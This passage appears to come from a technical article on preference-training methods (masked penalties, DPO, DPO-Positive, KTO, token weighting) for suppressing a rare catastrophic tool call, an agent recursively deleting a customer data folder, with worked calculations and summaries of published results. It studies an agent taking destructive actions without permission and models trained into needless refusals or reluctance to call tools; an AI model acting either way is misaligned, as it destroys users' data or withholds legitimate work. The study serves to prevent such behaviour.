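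The saturated loss is unsuitable for rare tool calls because it reaches its minimum at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$ and raises any probability below that point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the minimum is at 0.000045, so training could only about halve the starting probability of `data`. With $\beta = 0.2$, the minimum is at 0.0067, and the loss would make the catastrophic deletion more likely. Masked negative preference optimization avoids this because it reduces its updates based on how far the probability has fallen, not on its absolute value.

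### Where the probability goes within a position

A mask chooses the position of a penalty, but leaves open which tokens should gain at that position. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, give a precise answer. They look for the distribution closest to the original among those that give the unwanted token zero probability. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The solution is to remove the unwanted token and scale up the others equally:

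$$\pi_{\text{new}}(v \mid c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(v \mid c)}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}(\texttt{data} \mid c)} \quad \text{for } v \neq \texttt{data}.$$

For the three folder names from the earlier example, this differs noticeably from one full step of the log penalty:

| Token | Before | After the log penalty | Minimal update |
|---|---|---|---|
| `build` | 0.98 | 0.992 | 0.9801 |
| `dist` | 0.0199 | 0.0077 | 0.0199 |
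| `data` | 0.0001 | 0.000014 | 0 |

The minimal update leaves the harmless `dist` alone. *Targeted negative training* trains the model towards the updated distribution at each unwanted token, and towards the original distribution at every other position.

Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler combinations, similar to what a trainer might try first. One used the log penalty on unwanted tokens and ordinary fine-tuning on the rest. It made repeated words 17 times as common on one dataset and 38 times on another. Replacing the log penalty with unlikelihood put a stray "??" into 1.1% and 5.4% of outputs. Nothing in the loss specified the right token at the penalised position, so fine-tuning the surrounding tokens was not enough. For the build-folder call, the trainer knows the right token is `build` and can include it in the anchor.

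Targeted negative training also handles rare mistakes poorly. In its standard form, the push on a logit is the current probability minus the target probability. For `data` this is just 0.0001, which is as weak as the push from unlikelihood. A second form requires every target probability to be above zero, so the researchers add one in a million to each. This would make a token already well below that level more likely. Matching the original model at every other position is still useful, and a trainer can combine it with a stronger penalty.

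### An argument for keeping some weight on shared tokens

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *TD-DPO* that removing shared tokens from a preference loss can make the loss less effective. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to hold teaching conversations with autistic children without sycophancy, which here means affirming a child's mistake or following a change of subject. They built 912 preference pairs by asking GPT-4.1 to edit replies as little as possible. Their method multiplies the log-probabilities of the rejected reply's tokens by 2 where they differ from the preferred reply and by 0.5 where they are shared, and leaves the preferred reply unweighted.

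This model avoided sycophancy in 92.31% of test replies. When the shared tokens in both replies had zero weight, the rate fell to 87.91%, and the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 0.33% to 0.45%. Lai and colleagues conclude that shared tokens act as "contextual anchors".

The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the difference is only 8 of the 182 test replies. If the two models' errors were independent, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 16% of the time. The two versions also differ in more than the masking, because the masked one changes the weights in both replies and the original changes them in only one.

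The researchers' other variants allow a fairer comparison. The third column below, calculated from their weights, gives the net weight on a shared token before the two replies first differ, when both have the same context. A positive number means that training makes the token more likely.

| Variant | Weight on shared tokens (preferred, rejected) | Net weight | Replies without sycophancy | Repetition |
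|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on rejected reply only | 1, 0.5 | +0.5 | 92.31% | 0.33% |
| Weights on both replies | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 90.11% | 1.41% |
| Shared tokens masked in both | 0, 0 | 0 | 87.91% | 0.45% |
| Ordinary DPO | 1, 1 | 0 | 86.81% | 4.13% |
| Weights on preferred reply only | 0.5, 1 | −0.5 | 80.77% | 5.28% |

Lowering the weight from 0.5 in both replies to zero lost 4 test replies but reduced repetition by two-thirds. The best variant may work partly because it contains a hidden anchor term, since it is the only one that makes early shared tokens more likely, while the worst is the only one that makes them less likely. This is tentative because the variants also give different weights to the tokens that differ. The training replies were also only about 37% similar on average, so many shared tokens came after the first difference, where the calculation doesn't apply.

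### Masking, down-weighting or anchoring

When a dangerous call is not paired with a safe one, tokens known to be harmless should have zero weight in the penalty. In a preference pair, their net weight matters more than either weight alone, and it should be zero or positive.

A small penalty on the other tokens makes sense when the mask may be wrong. For example, a text comparison misses the decisive token when the agent writes `/srv/app` instead of `/srv/app/build`, so a strict mask applies no penalty. With a weight of 0.1 outside the mask, the log penalty gives a missed token with probability 0.0001 a push of about 0.1. Thirteen shared tokens with probability 0.99 get only 0.013 in total, which an anchor can easily offset. With the same weight, unlikelihood gives the shared tokens 1.3 and the missed token almost nothing, so it needs a strict mask.

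Most training runs will need both a mask, which limits the penalty to the decisive tokens, and an anchor. The simplest anchor is fine-tuning on the safe call, which teaches the model the correct argument. This is essential when the mistake is an omission, such as a missing `dry_run=true`. The anchor should cover only the safe call, because fine-tuning on the tokens after `data` in the dangerous call would train the model to finish a catastrophic deletion once it had started one.

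The other common anchor penalises the KL divergence from the original model. Its gradient on each logit is the difference between the current and original probabilities, so it starts at zero and grows only as the model drifts. This anchor needs no correct answers, and it preserves harmless alternatives such as a trailing slash. It also preserves the original model's faults and can work against the penalty. When the SafeCoder researchers applied SVEN's training to finished instruction-tuned models, they found a trade-off between security and working code as they varied the anchor's strength. SafeCoder avoided the trade-off, but it trains for security during instruction tuning. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* notes that it does not address repairing a finished model, which a developer needs to do after an incident.

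A third kind of anchor acts mainly on tokens that are losing probability. *TAB-PO* (2026) uses one for pairs of nearly identical structured outputs, which makes it especially relevant to tool calls. The paper found that several forms of DPO direct part of their updates at JSON punctuation and other non-critical text. Its restoration term protects vulnerable tokens in the preferred output from losing probability while the gap between the two outputs continues to grow.

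The choice of anchor data matters as much as the choice of loss. Yüce and colleagues define the conflict between penalising a token $i$ and keeping a model's other abilities as

$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta \left[ R(\theta) - R^* + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min} \right].$$

Here $R$ is the loss on the retained data and $R^*$ is its lowest possible value. Similarly, $\ell_i$ is the penalty on the token and $\ell_{\min}$ is its lowest possible value. If $\kappa_i$ is small, some setting of the parameters suppresses the token and still does well on the retained data. Computing $\kappa_i$ exactly would take a full training run for every token, but the definition is a useful guide to building an anchor set.

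For example, `delete` has a high conflict only if the retained data includes safe deletions. If it contains only emails and calendar searches, suppressing `delete` appears harmless. The same applies to `data`, which the mask singles out. The anchor set needs requests where `data` is the correct argument, so that the agent can still wipe the data folder when a user really wants that.

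## Preference pairs that differ by one small edit

A preference pair can protect some shared tokens without a mask. When both calls start with the same tokens, the preferred call pushes the probability of those tokens up, the rejected call pushes it down, and the two effects cancel. How much of the call is protected depends on where the edit falls, which loss the trainer uses and what the preferred response is.

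### Splitting the margin

The DPO loss depends on a pair only through the margin $\Delta$, the difference between its two log-ratios. Write $r(v \mid \cdot)$ for $\log \pi_\theta(v \mid \cdot) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid \cdot)$, the change in one token's log-probability since training began. For the build-folder pair, with $s_1, \dots, s_4$ as the closing tokens, the margin splits into three parts:

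$$\Delta = \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{9}\big[r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]}_{\text{shared prefix}} + \underbrace{r(\texttt{build} \mid c) - r(\texttt{data} \mid c)}_{\text{decisive token}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\big[r(s_j \mid c, \texttt{build}, s_{<j}) - r(s_j \mid c, \texttt{data}, s_{<j})\big]}_{\text{shared suffix}}$$

The prefix part and its gradient are exactly zero, because each term is the same function of the model's parameters, added once and subtracted once. This holds for any network, not only when training can adjust each logit separately. Training on the pair therefore doesn't directly make the tool name `delete` more or less likely.

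*TAB-PO* gives the same result for pairs of JSON records. Lai and colleagues argue that treating all tokens as equally important can disrupt well-formed shared text, and *TAB-PO* calls updates that go to punctuation and field names "gradient dilution". The result narrows this common complaint about DPO, because any direct effect of this kind must come from tokens after the first difference.

Because the two calls still have the same context at the decisive position, the gradient there raises the logit of `build` by 1, lowers that of `data` by 1 and leaves every other logit unchanged, before DPO's common scaling factor. Specifying `build` as the alternative fixes a weakness of the unpaired log penalty, which raises whichever alternative is already most likely, even if that is the irreplaceable `uploads` folder.

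The training signal on the suffix doesn't cancel. The closing quote follows `build` in one call and `data` in the other, so the model computes a different probability for it in each call, and the loss pushes one up and the other down.

As with a mask, the prefix can still change through shared parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small DPO step changes the preferred response's log-probability by approximately

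$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\, \nabla^+ \!\cdot (\nabla^+ - \nabla^-),$$

where $\nabla^+$ and $\nabla^-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities and $C$ is a positive number. The shared prefix drops out of $\nabla^+ - \nabla^-$, which is the direction of the update. It remains in the first $\nabla^+$, which measures what the update affects.

### When the prefix stops cancelling

The two halves must give the prefix equal weight. Losses that divide by length, such as SimPO, break this rule whenever the calls differ in length. Suppose the dangerous call stops at `/srv/app`. It then has 12 tokens and the safe call has 14, so each of the eight tokens before the first difference has a net weight of

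$$\frac{1}{14} - \frac{1}{12} \approx -0.012.$$

This is about a seventh of the weight on the dangerous call's closing quote, and it lowers the probability of the tool name. The sign depends on which call is longer. A missing `WHERE` clause or `dry_run=true` makes the dangerous call shorter, so training on omissions would make the model less likely to call the tool, while training on superfluous arguments would make it more likely. LPO also divides by length but avoids the problem by masking the shared tokens.

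Some losses use unequal weights deliberately. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected half of the margin by a factor $f$, so each prefix token has a net weight of $1-f$. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way on general chat data, with $f = 0.95$, had a perplexity of 4.5 on preferred responses, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO. (Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability.) Smaller factors weakened the contrast between the two responses. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the model scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$.

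With $f = 1.05$, the model soon produced unreadable text. A simple calculation suggests why. If both responses lose the same amount $D$ of log-probability, the margin changes by $-D + fD = (f-1)D$. When $f$ is above 1, training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making both responses less likely, since log-probabilities have no lower limit. When $f$ is below 1, making both more likely reduces the loss instead, but only until their probabilities reach 1. If the two responses are nearly identical tool calls, even a factor slightly above 1 rewards the model for no longer calling the tool.

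If the preferred response is a refusal, the two responses share no prefix. Suppose the refusal starts with `I` and the dangerous call with `delete`. The pair raises the logit of `I` by 1 and lowers that of `delete` by 1. If `delete` has probability 0.99, the log penalty on the whole dangerous call would lower the logit of `delete` by only 0.01. The push on `data` is about 1 in both cases, so relative to that push, the refusal pair lowers the tool name's logit about a hundred times as much.

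### Refuse, ask or call the tool correctly

| Preferred response | Where it first differs from the dangerous call | Direct push on `delete` | When it is the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't do that" | First token | Strongly down | The request itself is harmful |
| "Which folder should I delete?" | First token | Strongly down | The target is unclear |
| The same tool with `build` | Tenth token | None | The request settles the target |

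A refusal would be a poor choice of preferred response for the build-folder request, because the request is legitimate and the model could increase the margin by refusing more often without learning anything about `data`. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) raises the related concern that the usual safety pairs for chat models reinforce refusals the models would rarely produce naturally. Its method is to sample several responses, prefer the one that best combines safety with helpfulness, and discard the prompt if none is safe. This method suits tool calls when the danger is rare, because nearly every sample will be a usable safe call.

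A request for confirmation is less wasteful than a refusal, since the user can answer and the agent can then act. Many safety datasets reward such requests. The rubric that Plaut used gives its lowest safety score to an agent that runs risky calls without asking permission and probably causes severe harm. But training the agent to prefer a question over a deletion has the same direct effect as training it to prefer a refusal, which is to make `delete` less likely. A trainer who uses pairs that prefer a question should also include the next turn, in which the user approves and the preferred response is the deletion.

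Sometimes the best response is a different action. *SafeBranch* (2026) trains simulated household robots on pairs that share one state and history. In one example, where the task is to clean a dusty electric fan, the rejected action wipes the running fan with a wet paper towel and the preferred one turns the fan off first. The preferred action keeps the task going, but both responses begin with a sentence of explanation and differ from the first word, so nothing in them cancels. The same would happen with tool calls if the model explained itself before each one. To keep the cancellation, the trainer has to use the same explanation in both halves of the pair, which is possible only if the explanation doesn't already name the wrong folder.

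In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) used preference pairs to train models to ask a follow-up question when a request leaves out a required argument, and to admit that they cannot help when no tool fits. Training only on such cases can make a model too reluctant to call tools, so they added an equal number of pairs in which the preferred response is a correct call. They made the rejected response from the correct call by removing a required argument, changing an argument's value or dropping one of several calls.

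The table shows accuracy on two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. In one part the model should call a tool, and in the other no available tool is suitable.

| Model | Training | Should call a tool | Should not call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary tool-calling data | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B | Fine-tuning with When2Call data | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B | Preference training with When2Call data | 54.0% | 77.4% |
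| 8B | Ordinary tool-calling data | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B | Fine-tuning with When2Call data | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B | Preference training with When2Call data | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Preference training recovered all of the lost tool use in the larger model and about a third of it in the smaller one, while further reducing unsuitable calls. This is encouraging for anyone worried that penalising bad calls will also suppress good ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the altered-argument pairs, because Ross and colleagues changed the loss and the mix of data at the same time and did not train a model without those pairs. They also studied ordinary inaccuracies and did not measure harm.

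### Choosing the edits

Edits are most useful when they resemble mistakes the model might make. In *TAB-PO*, 60% of the pairs come from the model's own errors on held-out data. The researchers count how often the model confuses each label with each other label, then sample replacements in proportion to those counts. Other edits delete a record, insert a spurious one or change a link between records. All of them leave the output valid under the schema, so the model can't learn to identify the bad version by its broken formatting. For a deletion tool, the same method would replace the right folder with one the model has confused with it.

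It would rarely select a catastrophic folder that the model has never chosen. *TAB-PO* adds a small constant to each count so that every valid label has some chance of being selected, but experts supplied the other 40% of its pairs from known ambiguities. A trainer would similarly have to add the data folder by hand.

*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the choice of edit matters. The researchers prompted a 72-billion-parameter model to insert errors into correct tool calls. In one version, the model followed a general checklist of errors, such as an empty value or a missing argument. In the full version, it also had a checklist for each tool. On Seal-Tools, a test of tool names and arguments, four small Qwen models averaged 50.5 before training, 79.0 after training with the general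 errors, and 89.2 after training with the full version.

### How a small edit can lower the safe call

Pal and colleagues (2024) raised the main objection to such pairs in *Smaug*. They found that when two responses differ by only a few tokens, DPO can make both less likely, including the preferred one.

Their argument concerns the shared suffix. Suppose a closing token has probability $p^+$ after `build` and $p^-$ after `data`. The safe call pushes its logit up by $1-p^+$ and the dangerous call pushes it down by $1-p^-$. The two contexts are so similar that the derivation treats the two logits as one, which gives a net push of

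$$(1-p^+) - (1-p^-) = p^- - p^+.$$

A model fine-tuned on correct text usually gives the next correct token a higher probability after a correct token than after a wrong one. When it does, $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$, so the net push is negative and training makes the correct continuation less likely.

The size of the effect depends on the length of the suffix and the gap between the two probabilities. In the build-folder pair, each closing token has a probability of 0.99 in the safe call and 0.97 in the dangerous one, with a single alternative at each closing position. Suppose an update at one position applies fully to the matching position in the other call and not at all to different positions. For a very small step, the log-probability of `build` then rises by 0.0201 times the step size, and that of each closing token in the safe call falls by 0.0004 times the step size. The total fall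 across the four closing tokens is only 0.0016 times the step size, so the safe call still becomes more likely.

If the next argument held the text of a file, it could add more than about 50 such suffix tokens, and the safe call as a whole would then become less likely. The threshold is much lower for a model that already makes few mistakes. With `build` at a probability of 0.999, its log-probability rises by only 0.0011, and the losses on three suffix tokens are enough to outweigh that rise. Yuan and colleagues similarly find, in a simplified model where the prefix stays the same, that the preferred response loses more probability when the shared suffix is longer.

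This makes short tool calls a relatively mild case. The closing tokens of a call are mostly punctuation, which the model should predict confidently after either folder name. In a mathematical solution, an early wrong number can make every later step less plausible, so the gap between $p^+$ and $p^-$ may be much wider.

Yuan and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, where both responses become more likely but the margin still grows because the preferred one gains more. They observed this in one model trained to summarise online posts. This would be serious if the rejected response were a catastrophic call, which is another reason to track $\Delta^-$ separately.

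### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues' remedy, *DPO-Positive*, penalises any fall in the preferred response below its reference probability. With $r^+$ and $r^-$ as the log-ratios of the complete safe and dangerous calls, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[r^+ - r^- - \lambda\max(0, -r^+)\big]\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. If the safe call is at least as likely as before, the last term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Once $r^+$ falls below zero, the bracket becomes $(1+\lambda)r^+ - r^-$. Each prefix token then has a net weight of $+\lambda$, so the loss acts as an anchor that switches on when the safe call needs it.

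In the earlier comparison of two invented models, the whole-sequence penalty lowered the build-folder call's log-probability by 0.17, but the DPO loss was the same as for the masked penalty. With $\lambda = 5$, DPO-Positive would reduce that model's bracket from 4.62 to 3.77, which would raise its loss.

The check applies to the whole call, so it can miss a change in one part. If the probability of `build` rises from 0.98 to 0.99 while that of `delete` falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the two changes cancel out. A trainer should therefore track the tool name's probability separately.

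### The same problem in tool calls

Cui and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment with tool calls. In their example pair, the user wants the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The rejected response is identical to the preferred one except that it also passes `"n": 4` to the area tool. During DPO training on such pairs, the rejected calls became less likely, but so did the preferred ones. The gradient also shrank towards zero.

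The fall in the preferred calls' probability is direct evidence that Pal and colleagues' concern applies to tool calls as well as ordinary text. It is harder to tell how much the fall harmed the model, because Cui and colleagues give no benchmark score for the DPO model and some of the probability may have gone to equally good calls.

Their explanation of the shrinking gradient is less convincing. They argue that the gradient vanishes because near-identical responses have nearly equal log-probabilities and therefore a margin close to zero. But when the margin is zero, DPO's factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is 0.5, its usual starting value. Equal probabilities also don't imply equal gradients. If `build` and `data` both had probability 0.5, the pair would still push one logit up by 1 and the other down by 1. The gradient may be small because the prefix has cancelled, which is the purpose of the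 small edit, or because DPO has already separated the pairs.

For their own training they used *Kahneman-Tversky optimization* (KTO), which scores preferred and rejected responses separately against a reference point $z_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda^+\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r^+ - z_0))\big] + \lambda^-\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r^-))\big].$$

Here $\lambda^+$ and $\lambda^-$ are chosen weights, and $z_0$ is the KL divergence from the reference model, which training treats as a constant. Differentiating gives the strength of the push on each response:

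$$a^{\pm} = \lambda^{\pm}\beta\,\sigma(u^{\pm})\,\sigma(-u^{\pm}), \qquad u^{\pm} = \beta(r^{\pm} - z_0).$$

Cui and colleagues argue that KTO raises the correct tokens "given that" $a^+ > a^-$, but they do not show that this condition holds. At the start of training, $r^+$, $r^-$ and $z_0$ are all zero, so with equal $\lambda$ values $a^+ = a^-$ and KTO pushes in the same direction as DPO.

The condition becomes true later if the dangerous call moves further from $z_0$ than the safe one, but the difference is small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0$ near zero, making `data` 100 times less likely leaves $a^+$ only about 5% larger than $a^-$.

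That is enough to give the prefix a slight upward push, but not enough to protect the suffix. A correct closing token gains only if

$$a^+(1-p^+) > a^-(1-p^-).$$

With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, $a^+$ must be more than three times $a^-$. Under equal $\lambda$ values, this happens only after the dangerous call has become about nine billion times less likely. A trainer could meet the condition at once by setting $\lambda^+$ to more than three times $\lambda^-$, but then the protection comes from the unequal weights, much as in *DPO-Shift*.

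KTO training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's average score for tool names and arguments from 64.7 to 73.4. But the baseline was the model before KTO training, so the gain could come from the correct calls in the training data. It is therefore little evidence about whether KTO handles small edits better than DPO.

### Similar text or similar representations

*Unintentional Unalignment* disputes the idea that training on pairs with small edits makes the preferred responses less likely. It sorted pairs from a general chat dataset by edit distance and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. Edit distance did not predict which models would lose probability on the preferred responses, and in almost every group those responses became more likely.

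A measure based on the model's internal vectors ranked the groups perfectly. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the vectors the model computes just before each token of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2 = H^+ \cdot (H^- - H^+).$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall. The researchers then tested the score on training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. DPO on these pairs instead reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented this drop, and raised refusals more than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss did.

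In the second form of the equation, vectors from shared contexts drop out of $H^- - H^+$. In the build-folder pair, the model reads the same text before each of the first ten tokens, so only the last four vectors can differ, and the score should be fairly close to zero. The researchers found that vectors from different responses nearly always have a positive product, so a longer rejected response tends to have a higher score. By this measure, a dangerous call with an extra argument, such as `~/` at the end of a list of folders, is riskier to train on than one that stops too early.

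But a score near zero doesn't make a pair safe. If each response is a single token, the two contexts are identical and the score is exactly zero. The same researchers trained models on such pairs, and the probability of the preferred response fell sharply. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

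Logits alone can't explain this, because DPO would raise the preferred token's logit if it trained the logits directly. The cause is the vectors $w_v$ that turn the model's internal state into logits. If training changes only the internal state, that state moves in the direction $w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}}$. For example, if each vector were a single number, with −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes", the direction would be $-1 - (-2) = 1$, and the logits would change by −1, −2 and +1. The logit for "No" would rise relative to the one for "Never", which lowers the loss, but the logit for "Yes" would rise relative to both.

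The decisive position in a tool call also has one context and two competing tokens. `build` and `data` may have similar vectors because both are common folder names, and a third folder could gain probability while both of them lose it. The experiments on edit distance don't show whether this happens, because even the most similar chat responses may differ much more than two calls with one changed argument. A trainer can check directly by measuring $\Delta^+$ and seeing which tokens gain probability at the decisive position.

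### Extra weight on the edit

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result for small edits in *RLHF-V*. They asked people to correct only the false parts of image descriptions written by models. The 1,400 corrected descriptions averaged 64 words and between two and three corrections. Training on 200 pairs of original and corrected descriptions reduced false statements about as much as training on roughly ten times as many pairs in which people had only ranked two whole answers.

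Their loss replaces each log-probability in DPO with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\to\; \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

with $\gamma = 5$ and $N$ equal to the sum of the weights. The prefix still cancels if both responses have the same $N$. If a correction adds or removes words, $N$ differs and the prefix gets a small push. In the build-folder pair, a weight of 5 on the decisive token would raise the suffix length at which the safe call starts to lose from about 50 tokens to about 250.

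The extra weight helped less than the pairs themselves. On 146 test prompts, 65.1% of the responses contained a false statement when the model had only the preparatory fine-tuning. Ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs lowered this to 57.5%, and the weighted version lowered it to 55.5%, or about three fewer responses. With the extra weight, errors about position fell from 11.6% to 7.5%, but errors about number rose from 11.6% to 14.4%. Accuracy on general question answering stayed at 80.0% with either loss. Ordinary DPO on small edits therefore caused no visible collapse, although a moderate fall in the preferred responses' probabilities might not show up in a single accuracy score.

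### Masking the shared prefix

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, went further and gave the shared prefix a weight of zero. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of long reasoning texts that start the same way but reach different answers. Since the shared prefix already cancels out in DPO, the zero weight should not change the loss or the gradient.

Their results changed in both directions. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.0% on 500 mathematics problems and from 8.6% to 12.6% on a planning task. It fell from 10.0% to 8.0% on harder competition problems and from 78.9% to 77.2% on following instructions in English. The gain on the 500 problems is only 12 answers, which could easily be chance.

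The mask could have had a real effect through the fine-tuning term. Yin and colleagues had already added ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response to the loss, and the prefix doesn't cancel in that term. If their mask covered that term too, it removed the prefix from the fine-tuning. This would be a mistake for a tool call, because the prefix contains the tool name and the fine-tuning term keeps the name's probability from falling.

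The fine-tuning term itself made a much larger difference. Adding it cut the share of planning problems on which the model failed to reach an answer from 47.4% to 9.0%.

In a DPO pair, masking the tokens after the edit is more useful than masking those before it. A trainer can cut both calls off just after the first token that differs. The margin then depends only on the choice between `build` and `data`, and the pair no longer contains the suffix that Pal and colleagues' argument depends on. Fine-tuning on the complete safe call can then teach the model to finish the call.

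## Preference objectives that weight each token

Truncating a preference pair at the edit works only if the trainer knows where the edit is. Ordinary chat data doesn't include this information, and the two responses may share little text. Several methods therefore keep both responses whole and estimate how much each token should count in the preference loss. Researchers have tested them mostly on chat, reasoning and code. Of those described below, only TTPA targets tool calls.

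### The weighted margin

As before, let $r(v \mid \cdot)$ be the change in a token's log-probability since training began. Giving each token a weight turns the DPO margin into

$$\Delta_w = \sum_{t} w^+_t\, r(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \sum_{t} w^-_t\, r(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t}),$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w)$. DPO sets every weight to 1, and a fixed mask sets each weight to 0 or 1. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, show that several other methods fit the same form. SimPO, for instance, gives every token a weight of one divided by the response's length.

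In the build-folder pair, the weight $w^-$ on `data` sets how hard the loss pushes that token down compared with DPO. The effect on `delete`, which both calls share, again depends on the net weight, $w^+ - w^-$. A good rule would give `data` a large weight and `delete` a net weight of zero or slightly more. None of these papers contains a worked example of a dangerous deletion, so the weights below for that case come from applying the published formulas to the invented example.

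### TDPO

Token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO) sounds like a weighting method, but it doesn't single out any token. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that DPO moves a model away from its reference much faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. They measured this drift by adding up the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position:

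$$D(y) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The first version of TDPO subtracts the difference in drift, $D(y^-) - D(y^+)$, from the margin $\Delta$. Every token's log-ratio keeps a weight of 1.

For the build-folder pair, the new term has no direct effect on the folder name. The first ten KL terms in $D(y^-)$ and $D(y^+)$ have identical contexts, so they cancel and only the four closing positions remain.

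Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO balances following preferences and producing varied text better than DPO does. However, *TGDPO* (2025) finds that TDPO performs very close to DPO on three chat benchmarks. *TGDPO* uses an existing token-level reward to guide training on each token. Applying it to tool calls would require a reward that already scores `data` below `build` in this context.

### Contrasting two models

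Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate a token's importance from the disagreement between two models. One of them, $\pi^{g}$, leans towards good responses, and the other, $\pi^{b}$, leans towards bad ones. The weight is

$$w_t = \exp\!\left(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^{g}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{b}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, -0.5,\, 1.5\right)\right),$$

where the clamp keeps the logarithm between −0.5 and 1.5. The constant $\mu$ is 1 in the preferred response and −1 in the rejected one, so good tokens count more in the first and bad tokens count more in the second.

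The researchers built the two models in three ways. The first, which took the least compute, was to give one model two prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". The second was to fine-tune one copy on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones. The third was to train both copies with DPO, but with the labels swapped for one of them.

If the two models assign very different probabilities to the folder name, the path does get extra weight. The logarithm for `build` reaches its upper limit, which gives a weight of $e^{1.5}$, or 4.5. The logarithm for `data` reaches its lower limit, which gives $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. The clamp therefore limits `data` to 1.65 times the weight of a token to which both models assign the same probability.

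The weights on the tool name cancel only if the two models give it the same probability. If the logarithm for a shared token before the edit is $q$, the token's net weight is $e^{q} - e^{-q}$. Models trained on minimal-edit pairs should give `delete` similar probabilities, so $q$ should be close to zero. But if a trainer reuses two models from a safety dataset in which the preferred response is usually a refusal, the good model would give `delete` a lower probability. There $q$ could fall to −0.5, which makes the net weight about −1.04. The weighting would then push directly against the tool name, which ordinary DPO on the same pair doesn't do.

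In a chat experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and gave it harmful requests. A safety classifier rated 74.4% of the responses as safe after DPO. With TIS-DPO, the figure was 75.9% using prompts, 89.6% using the fine-tuned copies and 96.7% using the DPO-trained copies. Helpfulness scores on ordinary requests stayed at about 8 throughout. The benefit of the weights therefore depends heavily on the choice of contrasting models, and the version that worked best needs two extra training runs.

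The safe share was 74.9% with all weights set to 1 and 21% with random weights. Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as numbers between the two clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If that is literally what they used, about a quarter of the weights were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction. In that case, the 21% result is weaker evidence that badly placed weights do harm than it appears, and the comparison with equal weights is more informative.

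They also report that their method raised the preferred responses' reward while DPO lowered it. This doesn't show that the method avoids likelihood displacement, because they calculated the reward with the new weights. That reward can rise while lightly weighted tokens, such as a tool name, become less likely.

### The size of a gradient

TI-DPO, the method in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), scores each token by how much it affects a single model's last prediction. It takes the highest logit at the final step and calculates its gradient with respect to each earlier token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The token's raw score is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. TI-DPO then mixes these scores with a bell curve that favours the middle of the response, because other research had found that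 language models give too little attention to the middle of long texts.

This rule works badly for the build-folder call. The last token is the closing bracket, and a model can predict it from ` recursive` and `=true` whichever folder comes before them. The gradient may therefore give `data` very little weight, even though that token determines what happens to the customers' records.

The bell curve happens to help only because of the order of the arguments. In a call of 14 tokens, it gives `data`, the tenth token, about 1.3 times the average weight and `delete` only 0.3 times. It would give just as much extra weight to a harmless argument in the middle.

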